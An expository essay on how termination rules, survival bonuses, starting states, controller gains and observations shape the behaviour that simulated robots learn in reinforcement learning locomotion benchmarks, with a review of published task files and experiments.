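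The simulator's time step also limits the damping gain k_d. Jammot and Özdil show that when the simulator applies the controller's torque directly at intervals of h seconds, a free joint with inertia I is stable only if k_d is below 2I/h. The effective inertia is higher when the leg is on the ground, because the joint has to move the body above it and not just the light lower parts of the leg. Damping that works during contact can therefore make the leg shake when it swings, so a single fixed pair of gains may have to favour one phase of the step.

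The controller also changes exploration. Learning algorithms of this kind try new behaviour by adding random noise to the policy's output. Suppose a single joint has an inertia of 0.1 kilogram square metres and there is no gravity. If the noise is a fresh random torque of about 1 newton-metre every 0.02 seconds, the joint will typically have moved more than 2 radians after two seconds. If the noise is instead 0.025 radians added to the target angle, with k_p at 40 and k_d at 2, the immediate change in torque is the same, but the spring and damper counteract the motion and the joint typically stays within about 0.01 radians of its default angle.

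Random torques send the robot into many poses, including falls, while random target angles keep it near the default pose the designer chose. The default pose, like a reset distribution, therefore partly determines which states the learner practises in. The scale of the outputs also matters. Sood and colleagues multiplied their policies' outputs by 8.0 for torques and by 0.25 for target angles, values they found by trial.

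### Observations

If two states produce the same observation, a policy without memory has to act the same way in both. Hiding a variable therefore rules out every policy that depends on it, unless the variable can be inferred from the policy's other inputs.

Suppose a robot takes ten steps along a path with a hurdle at the sixth. Each completed step earns 1, and lifting the feet high subtracts 0.3 from the reward. An ordinary step at the hurdle causes a fall, which earns nothing and ends the episode. If the policy observes the robot's position, the best policy makes the robot lift its feet only at the hurdle and earns 9.7. If the designer hides the position and every step looks the same, the best policy makes the robot lift its feet at every step and earns 7, compared with 5 for never lifting them. Hiding the position therefore produces a high-stepping gait, even though the reward penalises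 high steps.

The reset distribution now matters as well. If three-quarters of the episodes started just past the hurdle, with four steps left, the best policy without access to position would never lift its feet, while the best policy with access to position could stay the same.

On flat, uniform ground, hiding the position causes no loss because the best action is the same everywhere. Gymnasium's Walker2D and *Half Cheetah*, a two-legged running task, omit the forward coordinate by default, and its humanoid omits both horizontal coordinates. These omissions affect the objective only if something in the task depends on location. A policy with memory could also avoid the loss by counting its steps to the hurdle.

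Adding a variable works the other way. A common addition is a clock signal for the gait, called a phase, which runs from 0 to 2π over a chosen period T:

φ = 2πt/T

Reda and colleagues give the policy a clock, the sine and cosine of the phase φ. If the other observations already contain the full state and the reward doesn't depend on the phase, the clock can't raise the best possible return. By the theorem about optimal policies, some policy that uses only the state does at least as well as any policy that also uses the time.

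The clock can still make some gaits much easier to find. When actions are target joint angles, a policy can swing a leg back and forth once every T seconds just by multiplying sin φ by a constant. Without the clock, it has to produce that rhythm from its joint angles and velocities. If two and three steps a second earn the same return, a half-second clock that drives one step per cycle makes the policy more likely to learn two, so the designer has influenced the step rate without rewarding it.

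In motion imitation, the pose that earns the most reward changes as the reference motion proceeds, so the motion's phase is part of the state. If the policy can't tell from the robot's pose which part of the motion comes next, hiding the phase from it could lower the best achievable return.

### The case against calling this reward design

Many of these choices can have only a learning effect, and in those cases it is odd to say that they specify what the robot should do. The size of a neural network also affects which gait training finds, but nobody calls it reward design.

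Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, make this case for controller gains. If a policy wants a torque τ, it can solve the PD formula for the target that produces it:

q_target = q + (τ + k_d × q̇)/k_p

A low gain only requires a more distant target. Gains therefore don't determine which behaviours are achievable, and Bronars and colleagues describe them as an inductive bias that affects how easily a policy learns. They found working policies at all four extremes of their range of gains in seven tasks, including following a commanded velocity with a simulated humanoid.

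*Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills* (Eßer, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) compares position, velocity and torque commands on several robots. According to the Lamarr Institute's summary of that work, *Action Space Design*, when the policy and controller run at the same rate, the controller amounts to one more linear layer at the end of the policy network. Good policies could often be transferred from one action space to another with similar results, and much of the difference in learning came from how the policy behaved before training.

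The argument is convincing for gains, as long as the target range is wide enough. That condition matters in Bronars and colleagues' own experiments, because they retuned the scale of the policy's outputs for each setting of the gains. In the jumping example, raising α from 0.25 to 0.625 would restore the missing torque. A designer does remove behaviours, even for a perfect learner, by fixing both the gain and a narrow target range, lowering a torque limit, or hiding a variable that the best action depends on.

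A choice that affects only learning can still be hidden reward design, depending on how the designer uses it. For example, a clock counts if the designer adjusts its period until the step rate looks right, but not if the designer adds it to save computing time.

| Choice | Objective effect | Learning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a fall | Yes, if the loss of later rewards changes which policy earns most | The learner gets no practice after a fall |
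| Reset distribution | None if an available policy is best from every state; otherwise it can change which compromise is best | Large when data are scarce; starts near the best policy's states help |
| Torque limit, removed action or slower commands | Yes, if every best policy needs what the designer removed | Fewer behaviours to try, but a tight limit can make a good gait harder to find |
| PD gains and default pose | None if the targets can produce every torque the best policy needs, when it needs it | They change what an untrained policy does and where exploration goes |
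| Target range | Yes, if every best policy needs a torque outside the available band | A narrow range keeps exploration near the default pose |
| Hidden variable | Yes, if the best action depends on it and the policy can't infer it | The policy can't learn habits tied to that variable |
| Added clock | None if the policy already receives the full state and the reward ignores the phase | Gaits that match the clock's period become easier to find |

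## What published task specifications contain

A designer who wants a robot to stay upright can encode that goal in the reward, the termination rule or the starting poses. Published task definitions show which of these designers have used. In the study behind the best-known claim for simple rewards, Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses.

### Three reward formulas

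The bodies are a planar walker much like Walker2D, with six motors, a quadruped with eight, and a humanoid with 21. They run along a track with hurdles, gaps, hills, walls or raised platforms, and the software builds a new course for every episode. In the main text, Heess and colleagues describe the reward as forward speed minus a small charge for torque, with a few extra terms that differ between bodies. Their appendix gives the formulas:

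Walker: r = 10v_x + 0.5n_z − |h − 1.2| − 10 × [h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Quadruped: r = v_x + 0.05n_z − 0.01‖u‖²

Humanoid: r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v_x is the speed along the track, v_y the sideways speed, y the distance from the centre line, and ‖u‖² the sum of the squared motor commands. The term n_z is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. For the walker, h is the height of the torso above the feet in metres. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

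The walker's reward depends mostly on speed. Being upright instead of upside down adds 1 per step, the same as going 0.1 metres per second faster. The third term penalises any departure from a torso height of 1.2 metres, so crouching to 0.7 metres reduces the reward by 0.5 per step. If the torso comes within 0.3 metres of the feet, the walker loses a further 10, as much as it gains from a metre per second of speed. The formula therefore rewards an upright, extended posture only weakly.

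The quadruped's reward has a similar term for being the right way up, which differs by 0.1 per step between its two extremes. The main text also mentions a penalty for straying from the centre of the track, but the quadruped's formula in the appendix doesn't include one.

The humanoid's formula caps the reward for speed at v_max, usually 4 metres per second. The penalty on squared speed keeps growing beyond the cap, so the formula in effect sets a target speed. Before the torque penalty, a humanoid running at 4 metres per second receives 3.94 per step, and one running at 6 receives 3.84. Running 2 metres off centre reduces the reward by 0.2 per step, ten times the survival constant of 0.02.

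The reward formulas for the walker and the quadruped include a term for uprightness, but the humanoid's has no term for uprightness, head height, torso height or back angle.

### The rest of the specification

Heess and colleagues experimented with two termination rules based on the humanoid's posture. One ended the episode when the distance between the head and the feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground.

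The second rule excludes crawling, rolling and deep crouching. The first is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify whether the distance is vertical. If it is a straight-line distance, the episode would continue for a humanoid stretched out on the floor and end for one curled into a ball.

The head-height rule also limits which obstacles are usable. The walker learned to crouch under platforms, but Heess and colleagues list no platforms among the humanoid's terrains. Under that rule, a humanoid could not have lowered its head far enough to pass beneath a low platform.

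The policies also receive a map of the ground. The walker gets the terrain height at 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. The other two bodies get a grid that reaches 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side, with fewer points further away. At 4 metres per second, the humanoid's map covers the next 1.4 seconds of running. Without the map or any memory, a policy would often have to use the same gait before a hurdle as on open ground. The map makes a well-timed jump possible, without favouring it over other ways across.

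Heess and colleagues split each policy's network into two parts. One receives only the body's own sensors, such as joint angles and foot contacts, and the other receives only the terrain and the position on the track. They found that this design learned much faster than an ordinary fully connected network.

Course layout also affects learning. A walker has to clear some hurdles by accident before it can improve, and it almost never does if every hurdle is tall. Heess and colleagues therefore compared courses that mix low and tall hurdles at random with courses whose hurdles grow taller along the track. The walker trained on rising hurdles improved faster on test courses of both low and tall hurdles, although the comparison shows only a representative policy from each type of training course.

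A course whose hurdles get taller along its length works much like a reset distribution that adapts to the learner. Every episode starts at the easy end, so an untrained policy meets only low hurdles and reaches the taller ones once it can clear those. The designer doesn't have to decide when to make the task harder.

### What a fall costs the humanoid

Suppose the humanoid runs straight down the middle of the track at 4 metres per second. Before torque costs, it earns

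4 − 0.005 × 4² + 0.02 = 3.94 per step

Heess and colleagues don't report a discount factor. A common choice is 0.99, which is also the default for the one-legged hopper in the reinforcement learning library MushroomRL (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*). At that value, the humanoid's discounted future reward is 3.94/0.01 = 394, and a fall that ends the episode forfeits all of it. The survival constant contributes 0.02/0.01 = 2, about half a per cent of the total, and this share is the same at any discount factor.

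The formula adds the constant on every step, whether or not the humanoid has fallen, so the constant discourages falls only because termination stops it from accumulating. Heess and colleagues write that a similar constant in their flat-ground humanoid task discourages falls "together with episode termination".

The termination rule is not responsible for all of the 394, however. As with the runner in the earlier example, it removes only what the fallen humanoid could still have earned:

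| What the humanoid could do after a fall | Reward that termination removes |
|---|---|
| Lie still for ever | 2 |
| Crawl at 0.5 metres per second | about 52 |
| Get up within 100 steps and run again | about 145 |

Heess and colleagues didn't test whether their humanoid could learn to recover from a fall or crawl. Getting up is at least a plausible goal, since Gymnasium has a separate task for it, Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, in which a simulated humanoid starts on the floor. If their humanoid could learn either behavior, the termination rule favored staying upright much more strongly than anything in the reward formula did. Otherwise, the rule barely changed the objective and mainly saved computing time.

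### The case for the terrain

Heess and colleagues can answer much of this criticism well. They adapted their reward functions from earlier work, and they say the rewards differ between bodies for that reason, not because of careful tuning. For each body, they kept the same reward on every terrain. They also don't claim that varied terrain is sufficient, so evidence that other settings mattered doesn't contradict them.

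The two simpler bodies, the walker and the quadruped, learned skills that no reward term specifically rewarded. The walker learned to jump over gaps, crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and it did so consistently across random seeds. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls and to distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it could walk around.

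The best argument that the terrain caused the difference in behaviour is that nothing else changed. If the same body, with the same reward, motors and sensors, jumps on one course and crouches on another, the courses must explain the difference. The argument is stronger for the walker, which crouched even though the height term in its reward slightly penalised crouching.

I find no flaw in this argument as an account of why behaviour differs between courses.

 

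However, it can't explain what a body does on every course, because the comparison holds those features fixed. The humanoid runs with its head high on all its courses, and on all of them the head-height rule ends the episode when its head drops.

The effect of the terrain may also depend on the fixed settings. A walker needs to crouch under a low platform if crawling is impossible or reduces its reward, but otherwise it might crawl. To separate the two influences, an experimenter would have to train the same body on the same courses under different termination rules. Heess and colleagues tried two rules on the humanoid but don't report separate results for them.

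Terrain is arguably a form of specification too, since a designer who wants jumping can build gaps. Heess and colleagues openly propose using terrain this way, so the design work isn't hidden. A gap specifies only what the body has to cross, and the learner still has to find the run-up, take-off and landing. The evidence for simple rewards is therefore good for obstacle skills but weaker for posture and gait.

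The evidence is weakest for the humanoid. Heess and colleagues report that its results tended to be sensitive to the termination condition, algorithm, exploration strategy, reward function and initial weights. The humanoid was prone to exploiting loose task specifications, which produced gaits they call entertaining but visually unsatisfactory. Its behaviour varied widely between seeds, and some different gaits performed equally well.

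For each terrain, they still obtained several humanoids that performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way, though their video also shows less appealing ones. Anyone who chooses a pleasing gait over others with equal returns is applying a preference that is not part of the reward or the terrain.

*dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind locomotion library inspired by the obstacle-course study. A programmer combines a body, an arena and a task, and the task contains the reward and the rules for starting and ending episodes.

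### The same bodies in different benchmarks

Benchmark suites allow a closer comparison, because several define a hopper, a walker and a humanoid. Gymnasium's versions follow the same plan as Walker2D (Farama Foundation, *Hopper*; Farama Foundation, *Humanoid*). *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) instead describes locomotion tasks with no terminal states and with rewards between 0 and 1. Isaac Lab, a more recent framework for training robots in simulation, combines the two approaches in its humanoid settings (*Modifying an existing Direct RL Environment*).

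| Task | Reward, apart from the survival bonus | Survival bonus per step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium Hopper | Forward speed − 0.001‖u‖² | 1 | Torso is below 0.7 m or leans more than 0.2 rad |
| Gymnasium Walker2D | Forward speed − 0.001‖u‖² | 1 | Torso leaves 0.8–2.0 m or leans more than 1 rad |
| Gymnasium Humanoid | 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1‖u‖² − a small contact cost | 5 | Torso leaves 1.0–2.0 m |
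| Control Suite Hopper (hop) | Torso height and forward speed | None | Never |
| Control Suite Walker (walk, run) | Upright torso, torso height and forward speed | None | Never |
| Control Suite Humanoid (walk, run) | Standing posture and a speed of 1 or 10 m/s | None | Never |
| Isaac Lab Humanoid | Movement, upright torso (weight 0.1) and heading (weight 0.5), minus effort | 2 | Height is below 0.8 m |

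Gymnasium enforces uprightness in its hopper, walker and humanoid tasks through termination, and none of the three reward formulas has a separate term for posture. The hopper may lean about 11 degrees and the walker about 57, while the humanoid has no limit on lean.

The survival bonus strengthens the effect of these limits. Gymnasium's humanoid receives 5 per step for staying in range, as much as it would receive for running at 4 metres per second. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing therefore yields a return of about 500, all of which is lost in a fall. Standing yields only 2 for the humanoid in the obstacle-course study. Termination therefore strongly discourages falling as soon as the Gymnasium humanoid can stand, but does little to discourage it in the obstacle-course study until the humanoid can run.

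The bonus can also act as a posture term, because version 5 stopped giving it to fallen bodies. If a user switches termination off, the humanoid still loses the bonus of 5 per step whenever its torso is too low.

Isaac Lab's settings include an explicit death cost of −1, but a fall loses the agent far more reward than that. Termination also ends the survival bonus of 2 per step, which is worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.99. Doubling the death cost would hardly change the total loss.

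The Control Suite enforces uprightness through the reward. Its humanoid's targets appear in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, an adaptation for another simulator. In the adapted walking task, the main part of the reward is a product:

effort term × speed term × upright term × standing term

The standing term is 1 when the head is at least 1.4 metres up and decreases below that. The upright term is 1 when the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical and 0 when the torso is upside down. The effort term varies only between 0.8 and 1. The formula multiplies these terms, so a humanoid that crawls at the right speed with its head near the floor receives almost no reward.

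While the humanoid is down, this has nearly the same effect as termination, but the two differ if it gets up. A humanoid that earns 1 per step, falls, and needs 50 steps to recover loses about 39 of its discounted total of 100, whereas it would lose all 100 if the episode terminated. The Control Suite therefore rewards all time spent upright, including after a fall, while Gymnasium stops all reward at the first fall.

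Even without termination, the Control Suite's design reflects its designers' intentions in more than the reward. Tassa and colleagues warn that it is easy to write a task that agents can solve by unexpected strategies, or "cheats". They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until at least one agent solved it correctly. This required judging which solutions were correct, but the finished files don't record the ones the designers rejected. The designers did allow some freedom of style, and their humanoid may run backwards or sideways.

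The starting states, commands and observations differ as well:

| Task | Starting state | Commands | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium Hopper | Upright at 1.25 m, noise up to 0.005 | 3, from −1 to 1 | 11 |
| Gymnasium Walker2D | Upright at 1.25 m, noise up to 0.005 | 6, from −1 to 1 | 17 |
| Gymnasium Humanoid | Upright at 1.4 m, noise up to 0.01 | 17, from −0.4 to 0.4 | 348 |
| Control Suite Hopper | Random configuration | 4, from −1 to 1 | 15 |
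| Control Suite Walker | Varied | 6, from −1 to 1 | 24 |
| Control Suite Humanoid | Varied | 21, from −1 to 1 | 67 |

To prevent memorised solutions, Tassa and colleagues never start a task from a single fixed state. Their hopper starts in a random configuration, so it may have to get up before it can hop. Gymnasium's hopper starts on its foot and never has to recover from a fall. The two tasks share a name and a general aim but require different skills.

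Comparing these suites doesn't isolate the effect of termination, because the bodies differ too. The Control Suite's hopper has four motors and Gymnasium's has three. The command ranges are also hard to compare, since their effect depends on the strength of the motors in each model.

The large difference in observations between the humanoids probably matters less for the objective. Of the 348 numbers in Gymnasium's observation, 45 are positions and velocities, and the other 303 are quantities the simulator computes, such as inertias and contact forces. When the maintainers removed further entries that were always zero, training became slightly faster, which is an effect on learning rather than on the objective.

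Some influential settings are accidental. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, according to the Farama Foundation, which set both to 1.9 in version 5. The best gait in the older versions may well have been lopsided. The mismatch seems to have been unintended, so it wasn't hidden reward design, but a researcher who tried to explain the gait from the reward formula would have missed the cause.

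Other settings must be chosen separately for each robot. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own model to set the permitted height range according to the robot's height. Its example for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, allows torso heights from 0.48 to 0.68 metres. This 20-centimetre range leaves little room for a deep crouch or a high jump, regardless of how speed is rewarded.

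### What changes when a suite copies a task

Designers adapting the Control Suite have moved the same preference from one part of a task to another. ManiSkill's version of the humanoid ends the episode when torso height leaves the range from 0.7 to 2.0 metres. It also starts the humanoid upright, with noise of at most 0.01, and adds a survival bonus to the walking and running tasks.

The running task changes most. ManiSkill replaces the product of posture and speed terms with

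r = 0.1 × (5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1‖u‖²)

Apart from the missing contact cost and the overall factor of 0.1, this is Gymnasium's humanoid reward. ManiSkill drops the terms for head height and an upright torso and relies on the termination rule instead. A reader who compared only the two formulas might conclude that ManiSkill had shown that running needs a simpler reward.

ManiSkill also switches off contact between the floor and every part of the body except the feet, so the simulation after a fall would make little physical sense, and a user couldn't study recovery just by removing the termination rule. The file contains a harder version with random orientations and joint angles, but the developers have commented it out and noted that it needs more testing.

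MotrixLab, another robot-training project, made similar changes. Its *2D Walker Robot* task ends the episode when the robot falls, which the original does not. In its *3D Humanoid Robot* task, the robot starts with its torso upright. The designers also changed the reward, multiplying it by a gait term that covers the direction of the torso and head, the angle of the pelvis and the height of the feet. The original humanoid could run backwards or sideways, and the gait term restricts this.

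Documentation of termination rules can be unreliable, so anyone who wants to know what a benchmark rewards in practice has to check the code. The documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gives both of the hopper's limits backwards, so that an episode would end if the torso rose above 0.7 metres or leaned by less than 0.2 radians. An upright hopper starting at 1.25 metres would fail at once. ManiSkill's task descriptions give an upper limit on torso height of 1.0 metre, but its humanoid starts at 1.3 metres and the code uses a limit of 2.0.

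Researchers still tend to describe the reward as the part of a task that should express the designer's intent. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) re-implement most of the Control Suite and add tasks for real robots. Their recipe is to build a simulation that matches the real world, encode the desired behaviour in a reward function, train a policy, and deploy it. They argue that reward design is hard to automate because it expresses what people want the robot to do.

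The recipe has no separate step for choosing terminations, starting states or action limits. Yet one of the suite's tasks is fall recovery, in which a four-legged robot has to return to a stable posture from arbitrary fallen positions. The designer can specify the posture in the reward, but the robot practises recovering only if the designer also lets episodes begin or continue with the robot on the ground.

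## Experiments on ending episodes and paying for survival

Published task files show where designers put a preference for staying upright. To measure how much difference that preference made, an experimenter has to change the survival bonus or the termination rule and train the robot again.

Scoring each policy under both rules helps to separate objective effects from learning effects. Suppose one policy is trained with termination and another without it. If each outscores the other under its own training rule, the rules favour different behaviour, which points to an objective effect. If one policy scores higher under both rules, training the other failed to find a better policy under its own rule, which is a learning effect. Few experiments report all four scores, but several report enough to distinguish the two effects.

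### A humanoid that earns 5,000 by standing still

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained Gym's standard bodies, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, with a deliberately basic algorithm. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations, with no neural network and no randomness. The algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite one, runs an episode with each version, and moves the weights towards the version that received more reward.

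Gym's humanoid receives a survival bonus of 5 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000. Earlier papers had nevertheless set low thresholds for success: Gu and colleagues used 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues considered neither meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000. The humanoid also earns 1.25 for each metre per second of forward speed, which gives a rough idea of what each score requires if we ignore the cost of effort:

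| Score | What the humanoid has to do |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | Stand for 500 steps, then fall |
| 5,000 | Stand for all 1,000 steps |
| 5,280 | Stay up and average about 0.2 metres per second |
| 6,000 | Stay up and average 0.8 metres per second |
| 11,500 | Stay up and average 5.2 metres per second |

With the bonus, the algorithm found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Standing still earns 5,000 in bonuses, while a humanoid that steps forward and falls after 200 steps earns only 1,000. To make up the difference, it would need another 20 per step from speed, which means running at 16 metres per second. Most early attempts to walk therefore lower the score. Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the bonus to help policies with random actions, whose noise keeps the body moving. A deterministic policy lacks this noise, so it can stay in a stable stance.

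Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. Their best humanoid policies then scored more than 11,500 on average. Standing still was never the best policy under the default reward, so the bonus interfered with learning by keeping this algorithm from finding much better policies. They give no scores for training with the bonus left in, so the size of the effect is unknown.

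Across 100 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Every run used the same reward and termination rule, so these evidently did not determine the style of movement.

A simulated robot can learn to stand still even when its actions are partly random. Pardo and colleagues trained Gym's hopper with PPO, an algorithm whose policies add noise to their actions. When rewards were not discounted and the policy could not observe the time remaining, the hopper learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus.

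### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda and colleagues varied the survival bonus and trained a two-legged walker in the Bullet simulator ten times for each setting. They used TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and left the bonus out when scoring every policy.

| Survival bonus in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls forward |
| 1 (the default) | Walks |
| 5 | Balances and never steps forward |

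The default bonus of 1 produced by far the highest scores. The test left out the bonus, so the walkers trained with it did better than the zero-bonus walkers on the same reward that the zero-bonus walkers were trained on. The bonus clearly affected learning by helping the algorithm find a gait that scored higher even when the bonus wasn't counted.

Standing still under a bonus of 5 is harder to classify. If the walker can walk without falling, walking earns more than standing whatever the bonus, and training simply failed to find it. But suppose walking adds v per step to a bonus of b and carries a constant chance of a fall that ends the episode. Standing is then the better policy if the chance of a fall on each step exceeds

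(1 − γ)/γ × v/b

With v = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about one fall in 100 steps for a bonus of 1, and one in 500 for a bonus of 5. A larger bonus can therefore change the best policy when every available gait is a little risky. During training, exploratory noise adds to that risk. Reda and colleagues don't report how often their walkers fell, so we can't tell from their test whether the larger bonus also changed the best policy.

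Adding a large constant to every reward can hurt learning even when it can't change the best policy. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, built versions of Gym's tasks that never end, where a fall returns the robot to its starting pose. Adding 100 to every reward in these tasks leaves the order of policies unchanged, but it reduced the walker's improvement over random behaviour by between 44 and 69 per cent, depending on the algorithm. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant adds 10,000 to every state's value, and errors in estimating such a large number can hide the small differences between good and bad states.

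### Counting the clock as a fall

Learning algorithms can also go wrong by treating a time limit as a termination. Pardo and colleagues measured the effect with PPO on Gym's hopper and walker, using ten seeds. They trained on episodes of 300 steps and tested on episodes of up to a million. Bootstrapping at the time limit gave significantly higher discounted returns than ordinary PPO. In one set of runs, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

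Reda and colleagues found the same with TD3 in Bullet, though they published only learning curves for this comparison and no table of scores. The gains were largest for the four-legged Ant and for Half Cheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the other bodies. A robot that falls early rarely reaches the time limit, so the error matters more as the robot improves. This may be why Pardo and colleagues saw ordinary PPO keep pace at first on several tasks and then level off.

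If the designer wants the robot to run indefinitely, the time limit mainly affects learning, because a policy that can't observe the time can do little to exploit the limit. Even so, two researchers can use the same reward formula, body and termination rule and get different gaits because their software handles the time limit differently.

### The hopper without termination

The strong form of the hidden-design thesis is that simple rewards work only because termination conditions specify what the rewards leave out. If so, a reward for forward speed should fail once termination is removed.

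Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested Gym's hopper, the same hopper without termination, and the Control Suite's hopper. They ran 30 seeds, far more than most studies of this kind. The algorithms they tested included SAC, which learns directly from stored experience, and MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model that predicts what the simulator will do next.

| Algorithm | Gym's hopper | Gym's hopper without termination | Control Suite's hopper |
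|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Learns the task | Similar return | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | No reward |

SAC and ALM performed about as well without termination as with it, which contradicts the strong form of the thesis. MBPO performed worse without it, but this must be a learning effect, because SAC reached a high return in the same task. Termination also explains only part of the gap between the suites. ALM still worked without termination in Gym but got no reward in the Control Suite, where the hopper has an extra joint and a different reward function. Voelcker and colleagues tried moderate tuning of MBPO and ALM there without success, although they note that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the task.

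This is good evidence about the hopper, but the hopper is a weak test of the general thesis. Wan and colleagues point out that MuJoCo's hopper can't stand up again after a fall, so ending the episode removes little future reward. Termination's effect on the objective should be larger for a robot that can get up quickly.

### When the robot can start again after a fall

Wan and colleagues tested something close to quick recovery. They used Gym's five running bodies and trained each in two ways. In one, the robot counts only the rewards it earns before a fall. In the other, a fall costs 10 points, the robot returns at once to its starting pose, and later rewards still count. They ran four algorithms ten times each for three million steps, and then tested every policy for 10,000 steps in the version that continues after a fall. They also varied the cost of a fall. The humanoid trained with SAC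 shows the pattern most clearly:

| Training condition | Reward per step | Falls in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A fall ends all reward | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| A fall costs 1 | 7.64 | 215.3 |
| A fall costs 10 | 8.01 | 163.5 |
| A fall costs 100 | 7.61 | 2.2 |

The rewards in the rows for costs of 1 and 100 leave out the cost itself, which would lower them by about 0.02.

With a penalty of 10, the humanoid fell about once every 61 steps, or roughly once a second, and still got more reward per step than the policy trained with termination. If a fall ended the episode, its return would be only about 310, compared with about 610 for the policy trained with termination. These estimates use a discount factor of 0.99 and assume that falls come at random. Each policy does better under the rule it was trained with, so termination changed the objective here, as it did for the runner and the walker.

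In the last row, with a fall penalty of 100, the humanoid fell almost as rarely as under termination but earned 7.61 per step instead of 6.16. By the same calculation, its return up to the first fall would be about 745, which is higher than that of the policy trained with termination, even though that policy was trained to maximize this return. Most of the reward lost under termination was therefore a learning effect, because the humanoid could have been both fast and safe.

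The walker's results varied by algorithm. With TD3 and PPO, walkers trained with termination fell less often and earned more per step. The test counted rewards after a fall, so termination had helped those two algorithms learn.

Resets unrelated to falling can also help. Wan and colleagues added a small chance of a reset at every step to five tasks that had no resets, and this generally produced much better policies. A swimming robot, for example, did badly without resets because its recorded joint angles drifted far beyond any it had encountered before. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved significantly without any resets, so changing the observations gave those three much of the benefit that resets had provided.

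### One fall rule on a hundred bodies

The effect of a termination rule also depends on the body. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained 100 simulated bodies to move forward on flat ground. The reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, with no survival bonus. They compared three termination rules: ending the episode when the torso fell below 20 per cent of its starting height, ending it below 50 per cent, and never ending it early. They trained each body under each rule with PPO and three seeds in MuJoCo, 900 runs in total, and scored all the controllers under the 20 per cent rule.

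An earlier project had evolved the bodies for different tasks. Compared with training under the 20 per cent rule, training without a fall rule reduced reward per step by an average of 45 per cent for bodies evolved for speed on flat ground, 28 per cent for those evolved to push a box over varied terrain, and 16 per cent for those evolved to move over varied terrain.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the controllers with no fall rule. Flat-ground bodies that had trained with the 20 per cent rule covered 44.5 metres per episode, while those that had trained without a rule covered only 31.2. Because falls didn't end these test episodes, the difference comes mainly from how termination affected learning. Bodies trained with the stricter 50 per cent rule also covered about 31 metres, so more termination wasn't always better. All runs had the same budget of five million steps, and longer training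 might narrow the gap.

The rules also changed which bodies ranked highest. The rankings from training with the 50 per cent rule and with no rule had a correlation of only 0.21, while differences between seeds alone would have lowered it only to about 0.89. A designer who chooses a body by its score on a simple reward is therefore partly choosing one that suits the fall rule.

Some of the rules were looser or stricter than their percentages would lead you to expect. Every torso was a sphere with a radius of 0.1 metres, and for the 28 shortest bodies the 20 per cent limit was lower than that, so a torso lying on the floor never triggered it. Gymnasium's Ant has the same problem, because its lower height limit is 0.2 metres and its torso has a radius of 0.25 metres. The 50 per cent rule, by contrast, ended nearly every episode within 20 steps for 11 bodies, mostly during the short drop from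 the starting pose. Qiu and colleagues checked that their main findings held without these bodies.

### Termination as an openly chosen design tool

Some recent designers explicitly use termination to specify behaviour. Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to ride a four-wheeled board without examples of skating. An episode ends if the foot on the board slips more than 5 centimetres, both feet are on the deck, the robot twists more than 0.4 radians away from the board, or its trunk drops below 0.40 metres. The designers added these rules to block particular unwanted solutions, such as standing on the board or crawling in a split.

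Over three seeds, the board averaged 0.27 metres per second and episodes lasted about half of the 1,000-step limit. Soenessardien and colleagues think the rules about foot slip and twisting mattered most, but they didn't test this by removing rules one at a time. Their reward also has 11 terms, including a penalty for idling on the deck, and training started from a policy that could already walk. The project is an example of a designer writing intent into termination rules, but it doesn't establish how much of the behaviour those rules produced.

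A termination rule can also depend on the reward. Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019), in *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, ended an episode whenever the reward for a single step fell below a threshold, which they lowered from 0.75 to 0.5 during training. The early threshold kept practice close to the reference motion, and the final threshold is part of the objective.

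*Stubborn* (2026) presents a method for teaching humanoids to follow motions and recover from falls. Once the robot strays too far from the motion, each further step ends the episode with a fixed probability. If that probability is 2 per cent, the robot has an average of 50 steps to recover. A fall is therefore penalised less than under ordinary termination, and the robot gets some practice at recovering.

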